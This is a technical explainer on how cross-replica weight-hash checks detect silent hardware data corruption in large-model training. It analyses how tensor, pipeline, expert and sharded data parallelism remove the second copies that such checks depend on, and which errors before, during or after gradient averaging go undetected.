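# Blind spots of cross-replica consistency checks in tensor-, pipeline- and sharded-parallel training

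## How a model is divided among accelerators and what a replica check compares

A replica check tests for hidden hardware errors in the training of large neural networks. Large training runs use hundreds or thousands of accelerators, such as graphics processors (GPUs), and usually keep several complete copies of the model, called replicas. On healthy hardware, the replicas' weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay identical down to the last bit. The training program periodically computes a hash of the weights on each accelerator, a short value computed from them, and compares the hashes of copies that should match. If two hashes differ, a chip has probably computed or stored a wrong number.

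A replica check can reveal an error only where two accelerators separately store or compute the same value. The number of such places depends on how engineers divide the model, and most ways of dividing it remove some of them. An error that enters anywhere else leaves the copies wrong but identical, so the check misses it. Those other places are blind spots even when the check works as intended.

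### One training step

Training repeats the same step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of text layer by layer and predicts each next token (a word or part of a word), and a loss function measures how far off the predictions were. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. If several replicas split the batch, they then average their gradients. Finally, the optimizer uses the gradient to update the weights. Most optimizers also keep running averages of past gradients, called the optimizer state, which carry over from step to step as the weights do.

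Most of the arithmetic uses 16-bit numbers, but the optimizer needs more precision. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, an account of how engineers trained a 176-billion-parameter language model in 2022, describes the usual arrangement, in which the optimizer updates a 32-bit master copy of the weights and then rounds it to 16 bits for the next step. BLOOM's 16-bit weights took up 329 GB, while a checkpoint (a saved copy of the whole training state) took up 2.3 TB, about seven times as much. Each GPU had 80 GB of memory, too little to hold even the 16-bit weights, so the engineers had to split the model.

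### Four ways to divide the work

Data parallelism divides the batch among replicas, each of which holds the whole model. With four replicas and a batch of 1,024 sequences, each replica processes 256. The replicas stay identical only because they start from the same weights and apply the same averaged gradient. A replica occupies a single accelerator if the model fits on one. Otherwise it occupies a group of accelerators, and one or more of the following methods divides the model within the group.

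Tensor parallelism divides the matrices inside each layer. For example, a block might multiply its input by a matrix A, apply a simple nonlinear function, and multiply the result by a second matrix B. With two accelerators, one holds the left half of A's columns and the top half of B's rows, and the other holds the rest. Each accelerator therefore holds a slice of every divided matrix in its layers. It computes half of the intermediate values and uses them to compute a full-size partial output. Neither accelerator can finish the layer alone, because the block's output is the sum of the two partial outputs. Hugging Face counts two such sums per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Because the accelerators must communicate for each sum, engineers normally keep tensor parallelism inside one machine, where the links are fast.

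Pipeline parallelism divides the model into stages, each a block of consecutive whole layers held by one accelerator or one group of accelerators. Activations (the intermediate results of the forward pass) travel from stage to stage, and gradients travel back. To keep later stages from idling, the training program splits each replica's share of the batch into microbatches and feeds them in one after another. Each stage sums its gradients over the microbatches before the update.

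Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains many parallel sub-networks (experts) and each token uses only a few. In the mechanism that *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes, a small learned router scores all N experts for each token and picks the K highest-scoring ones, for instance 4 of 128. The program sends the token's vector to the accelerators that hold those experts, multiplies each expert's output by a weight from the router, and sums the results. Each accelerator holds a few whole experts and none of the others.

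Real runs combine these methods. The smallest layout with data, tensor and pipeline parallelism together uses eight GPUs, two along each dimension. Each GPU then holds half of every matrix in half of the layers, a quarter of the model, and exactly one other GPU in the run holds the same quarter. NVIDIA's *Parallelism Strategies Guide* gives a larger case: Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, on 1,024 GPUs with 8-way tensor and 8-way pipeline parallelism. That makes 64 different slices of the weights, so 16 GPUs can hold each slice. (Part of that sixteenfold repetition comes from context parallelism, which splits long sequences between accelerators and leaves the weights whole.)

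The guide also gives the total number of GPUs as the product of all the dimensions, including expert parallelism, but this does not hold for its own DeepSeek-V3 entry. That entry lists 2-way tensor, 16-way pipeline and 64-way expert parallelism, which multiply to 2,048, on 1,024 GPUs. The expert groups there must reuse accelerators that serve a different dimension in the rest of the model. An assessor counting the copies of an expert therefore has to look at the expert groups themselves, because the replica count for the other layers can be quite different.

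### How accelerators exchange results

All this depends on a few communication steps, called collective operations, in which every rank in a group takes part. A rank is one training process, normally tied to one accelerator. The table below applies the definitions in NVIDIA's *Collective Operations* to four ranks that each start with four numbers.

| | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
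| Start | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 100, 200, 300, 400 | 1000, 2000, 3000, 4000 |
| All-reduce | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 |
| Reduce-scatter | 1111 | 2222 | 3333 | 4444 |
| All-gather, after the reduce-scatter | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 |
| Broadcast from rank 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

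An all-reduce sums the arrays position by position and gives every rank the full result. To average gradients, replicas divide these sums by the number of ranks, which is four in the example. A reduce-scatter computes the same sums but leaves each rank with only one piece of them. An all-gather collects one piece from each rank and gives every rank the assembled whole, so a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather is equivalent to an all-reduce. A broadcast copies one rank's numbers to the rest, with no arithmetic. Expert parallelism also needs all-to-all, which AMD's *Collective Operations* defines as an operation in which each rank sends a different piece to every other rank. In the example, rank 0 would end up with 1, 10, 100 and 1000.

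### Sharded data parallelism

Plain data parallelism wastes memory because each replica stores the same master weights and optimizer state. Sharded data parallelism divides this state among the ranks. The best-known scheme is ZeRO (Zero Redundancy Optimizer), from Microsoft's DeepSpeed library; PyTorch's version is Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP). ZeRO has three levels. The table shows what one accelerator stores between uses when N ranks share the state. It also includes the hybrid form, in which each of R groups of K ranks holds one complete copy.

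| Scheme | Weights for computing | Gradients | Master weights and optimizer state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain data parallelism | all | all | all |
| ZeRO-1 | all | all | 1/N |
| ZeRO-2 | all | 1/N | 1/N |
| ZeRO-3 | 1/N | 1/N | 1/N |
| Hybrid sharding | 1/K | 1/K | 1/K |

Under ZeRO-1 and ZeRO-2, each rank receives the averaged gradient for its own shard, updates that shard and sends the new 16-bit weights to the other ranks. In DeepSpeed's source code, each process keeps only the partition of the 32-bit master weights that it will update, along with the optimizer state for that partition. Every rank therefore ends the step with a full set of 16-bit weights but has computed only one Nth of them itself.

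ZeRO-3 also divides the weights, so no rank stores a full set. *DMuon-2* (Liu, Chengze and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in FSDP2, PyTorch's current implementation. The ranks all-gather a layer's weights just before computing it, and after its backward pass they reduce-scatter its gradients, which sends each shard's gradient to the rank that owns the shard. FSDP2 can either free the assembled weights after the forward pass and gather them again later, or keep them until the backward pass has finished. *DMuon-2* calls the second option ZeRO-2, but FSDP2 still divides the stored weights among the ranks, whereas DeepSpeed's ZeRO-2 keeps a full 16-bit copy on each rank. To tell which values a hash covers, one needs to know which "ZeRO-2" a team means.

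Hybrid sharding divides the model within a small group of accelerators, usually those of one machine, and keeps a full copy in every group. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *Zero-I/O Fault Recovery for Sharded Deep Learning via Dynamic Framework Dependency Rebinding*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on four machines with four GPUs each. Every GPU held a quarter of the model, and the GPUs in the same position on the other three machines held the same quarter. Within each machine, the ranks gather weights and scatter gradients as under ZeRO-3. An all-reduce across machines then sums the gradients of matching shards, and each machine runs the optimizer separately.

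Hybrid sharding replicates master weights and optimizer state, so several chips compute the same update separately, and a check can compare their results to detect errors. People who design training systems see this repetition as wasteful. *SS-HSDP* (2026) points out that the replicated state could be sharded further, and Liu and colleagues remove the repetition for most matrices by assigning each one a single owner in the whole cluster, which performs the update once and sends out the result. This is more efficient, but it leaves no separately computed updates to compare for those matrices.

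### Silent data corruption

Most of the ways hardware faults can disturb training are easy to notice. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of defective GPUs at ByteDance, distinguishes crashes, where the program stops abnormally, from detected unrecoverable errors, where the hardware or software detects a fault and ends the job. In silent data corruption, a fault produces a wrong value without raising an alarm, and the job continues using it. The damage may look like ordinary numerical noise, but it may also be severe. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) found that faults in one place could produce invalid numbers that spread through the computation, short spikes in the loss, or a lasting divergence of the weights.

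Such events are rare on one chip but routine across many thousands. Zheng and colleagues cite Meta's experience with 16,000 GPUs, where hardware failed about every 2.78 hours and silent corruption in GPUs caused roughly 1.4% of the failures. That is about one case every eight days, and Google has reported a similar rate of one every week or two for its own chips. Both figures include only detected cases.

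Accelerators use error-correcting memory (ECC) to protect against corrupted data. When the hardware writes a value to memory, it also computes and stores a few check bits. When it reads the value back, it recomputes the check bits and compares them with the stored ones. If a bit has flipped in between, the two sets differ, and for small errors the hardware can restore the original value.

ECC protects a number between writing and reading, so it cannot catch a value that was already wrong when it reached memory. Suppose a faulty multiplier produces 41 where it should have produced 42. The memory computes check bits for 41, stores 41, and later returns it without detecting an error. Such faults occur in the arithmetic circuits or in the small registers that pass values between them. Zheng and colleagues report that ECC covered both the processor memory and the GPU memory in their clusters,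 and that memory was not the source of the corruption they traced. The arithmetic therefore needs a separate check, and the obvious one is to compare the result with that of a second chip that has done the same calculation.

### How the replica check works

Comparing the weights themselves would mean sending hundreds of gigabytes between machines. A hash avoids this by reducing any amount of data to a few bytes. In practice, changing a single bit of the data always changes the hash.

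NVIDIA's *core.utils*, the reference page for a module of its Megatron training library, documents a ready-made check. Each rank copies its weights from the GPU to the CPU and computes their SHA-1 hashes, which are 20 bytes each. The ranks exchange the hashes with an all-gather across the data-parallel replicas. Each rank then compares its hashes with those of replica 0 or, with a stricter option, checks whether all replicas match. The function returns true or false, and the training program can halt the run if the result is false. Copying every weight to the CPU is slow, and NVIDIA advises against calling the function often. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar check in practice, with periodic hash comparisons across replicas whose weights each span many GPUs.

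A replica check can usefully compare only ranks that hold the same shard. In the eight-GPU layout, the GPU that holds the left halves of the first-stage matrices in one replica has a single counterpart, in the other replica. Any other GPU holds different weights, so its hash would differ even without a fault.

The check can catch an arithmetic error in the optimizer step. After the backward pass, the replicas average their gradients, and each applies the optimizer to its own copy of the weights using the same average. If a multiplication goes wrong on one GPU during this step, one weight ends up slightly different from its counterparts. Plain data parallelism exchanges gradients but never weights, so nothing overwrites the difference, and it normally persists. A check that runs only every few hundred steps can therefore still find it. By then, however, the faulty replica has been sending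 the others gradients computed from slightly wrong weights, so the team has to stop the run and go back to a checkpoint from before the error.

With two copies, a mismatch shows that something is wrong but not which copy is wrong, so engineers have to rerun the step or test both machines. With three or more copies, they can usually go by the majority, since two chips are unlikely to make the same mistake in the same bit. But several replicas can be wrong together, for example when they run the same faulty software.

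### Why the check needs deterministic training

A hash comparison works only if healthy chips produce exactly the same bits, because two weights that differ only in the last bit produce hashes as different as those of two unrelated models. Healthy chips don't automatically produce identical bits, because computers round after each addition and the result depends on the order of the additions. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 twice gives 16,777,216, because each sum is rounded back down, but adding the two ones together first gives 16,777,218.

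GPUs add up long lists of numbers using thousands of threads, and the fastest routines let each thread add its part whenever it finishes. In a 2026 explanation of its CUDA libraries, NVIDIA describes three settings for such sums. The loosest allows any order. The default fixes the order, so that the same GPU gives the same bits each time. The strictest guarantees the same bits on different GPUs, but large sums on an H200 then take 20% to 30% longer. The default should be enough for replicas that use one model of chip with identical settings, since the order of additions does not depend on which individual chip runs the routine. It may not be enough for clusters that mix generations of hardware.

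Communication between GPUs has the same problem. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* notes that fixing the algorithm for collective operations means giving up faster ones that suit the network better. The effect on overall training speed may still be small, as ByteDance measured a step-time difference of at most 0.01%.

Comparing weights across replicas does not require a deterministic backward pass. If one replica adds its numbers in an unusual order, its gradient changes slightly, but the all-reduce mixes that gradient into the average and gives every replica the same result, so the replicas stay identical. The all-reduce must deliver the same bits to every rank, and everything each replica does on its own after the averaging, above all the optimizer update, must be deterministic. Replay, in which engineers rerun recorded steps and compare the outcomes, needs determinism from the first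 operation to the last.

Comparing gradients across replicas is a poor check on the forward and backward passes, which contain nearly all the arithmetic of a training step. Each replica processes different text, so the gradients should differ before they are averaged, and there is no correct value to compare them with unless the team deliberately gives two replicas the same batch. The all-reduce then makes the gradients equal, so comparing them afterwards reveals little about whether each replica computed its own correctly.

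### Where copies can match and still be wrong

A replica check cannot detect errors in shards that have no replica. Under ZeRO-3 across the whole cluster, for instance, each master weight exists once, so there is no second hash to compare. The check also misses errors in inputs that all replicas share, such as training data, a checkpoint that every replica loads, or the code itself, because these errors produce the same wrong weights in every replica.

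The remaining errors enter in a step whose result goes to every copy. In the four-rank example, suppose a fault on rank 2 changes its third number from 300 to 900. The all-reduce then gives all four ranks 3,933 instead of 3,333. Each rank applies the same wrong gradient to the same weights, so the hashes match.

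## Analysis: which parts of a model have a second copy

Before a run starts, engineers can work out most of what a replica check could cover by counting the ranks that hold the same values for each tensor (an array of numbers, such as a weight matrix). For example, a run on 1,024 accelerators might use 8-way tensor parallelism, 8-way pipeline parallelism and 16 data-parallel ranks. Tensor and pipeline parallelism cut the model into 8 × 8 = 64 slices, and 16 ranks work with each slice. If the model has 320 billion weights and no experts, each slice has 5 billion weights.

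A check can compare a rank only with the 15 others that work with the same slice. *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026), a system for locating faulty ranks, finds these peers by giving every rank an address with one coordinate for each kind of parallelism. Where full replicas exist, two ranks are peers if their addresses differ only in the replica coordinate. Suppose the run numbers its ranks from zero, with the tensor position changing fastest, then the pipeline stage, then the replica. Rank 27 then has tensor position 3 in stage 3, and its peers are ranks 91, 155 and so on, at intervals of 64. Rank 28 is probably in the same machine as rank 27, but it holds a different part of every matrix that tensor parallelism splits.

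The number of peers also determines what engineers can learn from a mismatch. Wang identifies a faulty rank only if more than half of its group is healthy and agrees, so a group of 16 can tolerate up to seven faulty members.

### Why splitting a model creates no copies

Wang's general rule is that tensor, pipeline, context and expert parallelism divide the work, and only data parallelism repeats it. When tensor parallelism splits a matrix by columns, only one accelerator computes each output number. When it splits a matrix by rows, the eight partial outputs have the same shape, but they are different terms of one sum, so no two should match. In pipeline parallelism, a layer's matrices exist only in that layer's own stage.

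With a fixed number of accelerators, splitting the model into more slices therefore leaves fewer copies of each slice. In the example, raising tensor parallelism from 8 to 16 gives 128 slices, with only eight ranks for each.

Large runs usually have some peers. Wang lists six published configurations, which range from 6 peers per slice (a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs) to 192 (a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288). Llama 3's 405-billion-parameter model had 128. But these figures count ranks that compute with the same slice, and those ranks may not each store the slice's master weights. The run with 192 peers used ByteDance's training system. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes that system's data-parallel step as a reduce-scatter of gradients, an update, and an all-gather of weights, with each rank keeping only a fraction of the state. If all 192 ranks shared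 the state in this way, there was only one copy of each master weight.

### Copies under four layouts

In the table below, the first number in each cell is the number of ranks that hold a value between uses, and the second is the number that computed it separately. An average that a collective operation delivers to many ranks counts as one computation. "Working weights" are the 16-bit weights used in the forward and backward passes, and "moments" are the optimizer's running averages.

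| Tensor | Plain replication | Sharded optimizer | Full sharding | Sharding over 8, two replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working weights | 16 / 16 | 16 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 |
| Master weights | 16 / 16 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 |
| Moments | 16 / 16 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 |
| Gradients before averaging | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Gradients after averaging | 16 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 1 |
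| Activations inside split layers | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Expert weights, if 64 ranks share the experts | 2 / 2 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 |
| Normalization weights | 128 / 128 | 128 / 8 | 8 / 8 | 16 / 16 |

The counts follow by multiplication from the layout definitions. Published sources state only some of them directly, mainly that a sharded optimizer leaves one copy of its state and that full sharding also divides the weights. The rows for activations and for gradients before averaging are all ones because each replica processes different text.

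**Plain replication** gives the check the most copies to compare, since 16 ranks update every slice separately, but the check covers only the tensors that the program hashes. The ready-made function in NVIDIA's Megatron library hashes the parameters of the model's modules, so it leaves out the moments and any master weights that the optimizer stores separately. An error in those tensors reaches the working weights only if it survives rounding, and BF16, the 16-bit format in common use, keeps only eight significant binary digits. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NeMo-DCR*, measured the effect of this rounding while training six language models by reinforcement learning, and found that only 0.6% to 1.2% of the stored weights changed in a step. Pre-training usually takes larger steps, so more weights should change, but a small error in a master weight can still stay below the rounding threshold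 for some time. Hashing the master weights and moments directly would expose such an error at once.

**A sharded optimizer** (ZeRO-1 or ZeRO-2) produces the most misleading count. All 16 ranks hold the working weights, and their hashes match on healthy hardware, but one rank computed each value and sent it to the others. Matching hashes therefore show only that the values arrived intact and have not changed since. Each step's new values also overwrite any copy that did change, so a check that runs every few hundred steps would miss nearly all such changes. The master weights and moments have no second copy. *Fault-Tolerant Hybrid-Parallel Training at Scale with Reliable and Efficient In-memory Checkpointing* (2023) states that dividing the optimizer's parameters among the data-parallel ranks removes their inherent redundancy. The layout is common in recent large runs. Wang notes that Kimi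 K2.5 used ZeRO-1 and GLM-5 sharded its gradients, and that neither model's report gives a fixed number of data-parallel ranks, so an outsider cannot compute the first number in the table for either model.

**Full sharding** (ZeRO-3 or FSDP across all 16 ranks) stores each value on only one rank. All 16 ranks hold a layer's gathered weights while they compute it, but these copies come from the same stored shards, so comparing them can only test whether the weights were delivered correctly. The checkpoint doesn't add a second copy of the optimizer state either, because each GPU writes only its own shard, as *LLMTailor* (2026) explains. If all the ranks receive the same input and gather the same weights, their outputs should match, and Wang uses this to form peer groups where no replicas exist. This tests the chips, but not whether the stored weights are right.

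**Sharding over 8 with two replicas** restores a second, separately updated copy of everything the optimizer changes, but two copies cannot provide a majority to show which one is wrong. After a mismatch, Wang's system reports both ranks so that engineers can take them out of service, accepting the loss of one healthy machine. The state then has to come from a checkpoint taken before the last successful comparison. Chen and Zhu's 16-GPU run used the same kind of layout but sharded the model over four GPUs, which left four copies of each shard, enough for a three-to-one vote.

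### What another copy costs in memory

Sharding saves memory by removing copies, so the saving and the loss of coverage have the same size. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts four numbers per weight: the weight itself, its gradient and two moments. For P weights and N ranks, it gives the following storage per rank:

- plain data parallelism: 4P
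- ZeRO-1: 2P + 2P/N
- ZeRO-2: P + 3P/N
- ZeRO-3: 4P/N

With 16 ranks, these come to 4P, 2.125P, 1.19P and 0.25P. Multiplying each by 16 and dividing by the 4P distinct numbers gives the average number of ranks that hold each number: 16, 8.5, 4.75 and 1. The ZeRO-1 average of 8.5 is misleading because it combines values held by all 16 ranks with moments held by only one.

These formulas leave out the separate master weights. With them, the optimizer's data takes 12 bytes per weight, or 60 GB for a slice of 5 billion. Working weights and 16-bit gradients take another 20 GB if the ranks keep them whole, as under ZeRO-1. Plain replication would therefore fill an 80 GB accelerator before it stored a single activation. But the choice is not only between 16 copies and one, because the ranks can divide the optimizer's data over smaller groups:

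| Ranks that divide the optimizer's data | Separately updated copies | Optimizer data per accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 3.75 GB |
| 8 | 2 | 7.5 GB |
| 4 | 4 | 15 GB |
| 2 | 8 | 30 GB |
| 1 | 16 | 60 GB |

A second copy takes 3.75 GB on each accelerator, which seems a small amount of memory for being able to detect a wrong update at all. Going from two copies to four takes another 7.5 GB and makes a majority possible. A team that wants three copies has to use four, because sixteen ranks do not divide evenly into three groups. Each rank also has to update two or four times as many weights, though the optimizer step is normally a small part of the work.

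### Why experts can have fewer copies

In a mixture-of-experts model, the number of copies can differ between layers of the same run. Each pipeline stage in the example has 1,024 / 8 = 128 ranks. Tensor parallelism divides the attention matrices across groups of eight ranks, so each slice has 16 copies. Expert parallelism can spread the experts across many more ranks. If it spreads one full set of experts across 64 ranks, the stage holds two sets, so each expert has two copies. If it spreads one set across all 128 ranks, each expert has only one copy, while each attention slice still has 16.

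For expert parameters, DeepSpeed's source code replaces the ordinary data-parallel group with a separate expert data-parallel group and divides the optimizer state over that group. A replica check must also use the expert group, because a check across the ordinary group would compare different experts and raise an alarm on healthy hardware. Skipping the experts would stop these false alarms, but the check would then miss faults in the experts.

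Most of the weights in a mixture-of-experts model can lack a second copy. In the DeepSeek-V3 layout from NVIDIA's guide, each pipeline stage has 64 GPUs. With 2-way tensor and 64-way expert parallelism, 32 of them hold each half of the attention matrices, but only one holds each expert. Experts also make up most of the weights in such models. Poolside's Laguna M.1 has 225.8 billion weights and uses 23.4 billion of them for any one token, so about 90% are in experts that a given token does not use. In a model with those proportions and DeepSeek-V3's layout, a replica check could compare at most about a tenth of the weights.

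Poolside avoids the problem by using expert parallelism in place of tensor parallelism in its mixture-of-experts layers. The number of ranks that share the experts, multiplied by the number that split a single expert, must equal the degree of tensor parallelism. Poolside spreads each set of experts across eight GPUs and does not split individual experts, so each expert is held by as many GPUs as the other parts of the model.

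### Duplicates inside a tensor-parallel group

Without sequence parallelism, the ranks of a tensor-parallel group duplicate some computation even though they belong to one replica. After the all-reduce that completes a block, all eight ranks hold the same vectors. Each rank then adds the block's output to the block's input and normalizes the result, rescaling each token's vector to a standard size and multiplying it by a small set of learned normalization weights.

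A program can hash these activations on all eight ranks just before the next split matrix and compare the hashes. If one chip computed the normalization incorrectly, its hash will differ from the other seven. The comparison has to happen at that point because the faulty rank then multiplies the wrong vector by its part of the matrix, and the next all-reduce adds its partial output to the others, leaving all eight ranks with the same wrong result. The comparison also misses any error inside a split matrix, because the all-reduce has already spread it to every rank.

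Sequence parallelism removes the duplicate activations. As Jiang, Lin and colleagues explain, it splits normalization along the sequence to save activation memory, so each of the eight ranks normalizes a different eighth of the tokens. An all-gather then gives every rank the full sequence before the next matrix multiplication. Because each token is normalized on only one rank, comparing the eight gathered copies can reveal errors in the all-gather but not in the normalization.

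In both cases, every rank holds a full copy of the normalization weights, so comparing the copies within a tensor-parallel group can reveal an error that a comparison across replicas does not detect. Suppose that, without sequence parallelism, the chip at tensor position 3 in replica 5 computes a wrong gradient for a normalization weight. The run averages this gradient over the 16 ranks at position 3, one in each replica, and all of them apply the same wrong update. Their hashes therefore match across replicas, but within each replica the weights at position 3 now differ from those at the other seven positions. The difference normally stays in the weights, so even an occasional check can find it. BLOOM's engineers found normalization weights that differed within tensor-parallel groups.

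This second comparison is weaker under sequence parallelism, because each rank processes only its own tokens and computes only part of the gradient for the normalization weights. NVIDIA's *core.distributed.finalize_model_grads*, the reference page for the Megatron code that finishes the gradients, describes an all-reduce that combines these parts across the tensor-parallel ranks. A wrong part therefore reaches all eight positions and, through data-parallel averaging, all 128 ranks of the stage. The eight positions still apply their updates separately, so comparing them still covers the optimizer step, even under full sharding, where each position has its own owner for the same normalization weight. Because of these eight copies, the last row of the first table never falls to one.

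These duplicates cover little of the model. A typical layer that represents each token by 16,384 numbers has about 3.2 billion matrix weights and 32,768 normalization weights, or about one normalization weight for every 100,000 matrix weights. Normalization's share of the arithmetic is similarly small. Comparing the duplicates may still be somewhat more useful than these shares suggest, because normalization needs a square root and a division, which run on the GPU's units for complex mathematical functions, while matrix products run on its Tensor Cores. Zheng and colleagues found that the units for complex functions failed more often than Tensor Cores among ByteDance's defective GPUs.

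A few other duplicates exist in particular models:

- **Tied embeddings.** Some models use one table both to turn tokens into vectors at the start and to score the possible next tokens at the end. With pipeline parallelism, the first and last stages each keep a copy, and NVIDIA's code sums the two stages' gradients to keep the copies in step. In the example, that doubles the holders of each slice of the table from 16 to 32. Under a sharded optimizer or full sharding, the two stages still update the table separately, so its master weights have two copies where other matrices have one.
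- **Embedders in diffusion models.** These models may keep a full copy of certain small components, such as the one that encodes the time step, on every pipeline stage.
- **Router biases.** In some mixture-of-experts models, the router adds a bias to each expert's score to balance the load. NVIDIA's code first sums the token counts over all tensor-, context- and data-parallel ranks. Every rank of a stage should then arrive at the same bias, which makes 128 copies in the example.
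- **Whole attention layers.** Poolside's software can switch a component from tensor to sequence parallelism, and for attention this means that each rank processes whole sequences with a full set of attention weights. The switch removes duplicate activations but gives every attention matrix eight times as many holders.

### Checks that close the gaps

The most direct remedy is to keep at least two, and preferably three, separately computed copies of every shard, including master weights, moments and experts. Where accelerators lack the memory, the host computer's memory may have room. *Fault-Tolerant Hybrid-Parallel Training at Scale with Reliable and Efficient In-memory Checkpointing* proposes keeping replicas of other ranks' optimizer parameters there so that training can recover from a crash. Such a replica could also serve as a check if the host computes it by repeating the update from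 the same gradient, and if the host's processor rounds exactly as the GPU does. If the system only copies the owning rank's result, the replica will contain any error in that result.

Comparing more copies does not expose an error when all of them receive the same wrong value, such as an incorrect averaged gradient. Wang points out that under a majority vote, a faulty value even counts as correct if most of the group has it.

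Teams can add the comparison inside tensor-parallel groups with little overhead. The normalization weights are small enough to hash in full. Activations are larger, but a program can sample one layer at a time, and the ranks need to exchange only the hashes. Wang computes a 64-bit hash mostly on the accelerator, which avoids the slow copy to the CPU that Megatron's function requires, and includes the tensor's shape and number format in the hash. If the model uses dropout (randomly setting some activations to zero during training), the ranks must draw the same random numbers, or their hashes will differ even when the chips are healthy. The comparison does not cover the split matrices, which hold almost all the weights, so it can only supplement copies of the shards.

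If a shard has no second copy, its owner can still check it for changes by hashing it right after the update and comparing that hash with one computed just before the next use. For master weights and moments, the next use is the following update, so the check spans an entire forward and backward pass. Under full sharding, the owner should also verify the working weights before it sends them to the other ranks. The check takes little time if the accelerator computes the hash. At a memory speed of 3 TB per second, it can read 3.75 GB of optimizer data in a little over a millisecond.

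Existing tools do something similar for files. NVIDIA's *core.dist_checkpointing.validation* documents one function that records a SHA-256 hash for every file in a checkpoint and another that later recomputes the hashes and raises an error if a file has changed or disappeared. Hashing after every step is also feasible, at least in small runs. *ZOCheck* (2026) hashed all of a model's parameters after each fine-tuning step to test whether training resumed correctly after a failure. Runs with one and with three interruptions matched an uninterrupted run bit for bit. Because the test compared two runs, it could also have exposed a wrong computation, but it required training twice.

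Hashing a stored shard catches a flipped bit that error-correcting memory missed, or a software bug that writes to the wrong part of memory. Such missed bit flips seem rare, since memory was not the source of the corruption that Zheng and colleagues traced. The check is probably more useful where data leaves the accelerator, for example when DeepSpeed moves master weights and optimizer state to CPU memory to save space on the accelerator.

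Like error-correcting memory, it cannot detect a value that was computed incorrectly before the owner stored it, so the wrong value goes into the next checkpoint with a valid hash. To detect such an error without a second copy, a team needs to test the arithmetic itself, for example with an algebraic checksum or a fingerprint from a repeated computation.

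## Analysis: errors before, during and after the averaging of gradients

A replica check can compare copies of a value only if more than one rank holds it. The check detects an error only if those copies differ, which depends partly on whether the error enters the training step before the replicas average their gradients, during the averaging, or afterwards, when the optimizer changes the weights.

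In this example, four replicas, each on a single accelerator, hold a weight with the value 1.000. In one step, ranks 0 to 3 compute gradients of 0.10, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.10 for this weight. The gradients add up to 0.40, and their mean is 0.10. The simplest optimizer multiplies the mean by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight should be 1.000 − 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.990. Each fault in the table makes it 0.980 on at least one rank.

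| Fault | New weight on ranks 0, 1, 2, 3 | Weight hashes |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 2 computes a gradient of 0.48 instead of 0.08 | 0.980, 0.980, 0.980, 0.980 | match |
| The all-reduce produces a sum of 0.80 instead of 0.40 | 0.980, 0.980, 0.980, 0.980 | match |
| Rank 2 miscalculates the update of its own copy | 0.990, 0.990, 0.980, 0.990 | differ |
| The owner miscalculates the update and sends it to all ranks | 0.980, 0.980, 0.980, 0.980 | match |

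### Before the averaging

Suppose a multiplication error in the backward pass changes rank 2's gradient to 0.48. The mean becomes 0.20, and all four ranks apply it to reach 0.980. Every calculation after the averaging is correct, so comparing their results across ranks doesn't reveal the error.

Adding replicas reduces the wrong gradient's effect on the mean, from a shift of 0.10 with four replicas to 0.025 with sixteen, but comparing the replicas still doesn't reveal the error because they all get the same shift.

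This blind spot covers everything that contributes to a replica's gradient: the forward pass, the activations sent between pipeline stages, the sums that combine partial outputs in tensor parallelism, and the addition of gradients over microbatches. Altenbernd and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier recommendation to compare checksums of weights and optimizer state across replicas.

An extreme error on one replica can erase every replica's gradient for a step. Training programs commonly clip gradients, scaling them all down if their norm (the overall length of the gradient) exceeds a limit. If one replica's values are so large that the norm becomes infinite, the scaling factor becomes zero, and the optimizer moves the weights only by its running average of past gradients. The hashes still match, although a log of the norm would make this particular fault obvious.

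### During the averaging

In most all-reduce algorithms, one device finishes each sum and the others copy it. *Demystifying NCCL* (2025), an analysis of NVIDIA's communication library, sets out the steps of the ring version, in which each rank sends only to its neighbour. For the example weight, they could run as follows:

1. Rank 0 sends 0.10 to rank 1.
2. Rank 1 adds its own 0.12 and sends 0.22 to rank 2.
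3. Rank 2 adds 0.08 and sends 0.30 to rank 3.
4. Rank 3 adds 0.10, stores the finished sum of 0.40 and sends it to rank 0.
5. Rank 0 stores 0.40 and passes it on unchanged to rank 1, which passes it to rank 2.

The library divides the gradient array into four chunks and moves them around the ring at the same time, so each rank finishes the sums for one chunk. If any of the three additions above comes out 0.40 too high, rank 3 ends up with 0.80 and sends it to the other ranks. *R2CC* (2025) describes the same two phases, a reduce-scatter and then an all-gather, in AMD's library. Both libraries also have a tree version, in which partial sums travel up to a root that does the last addition and broadcasts the result.

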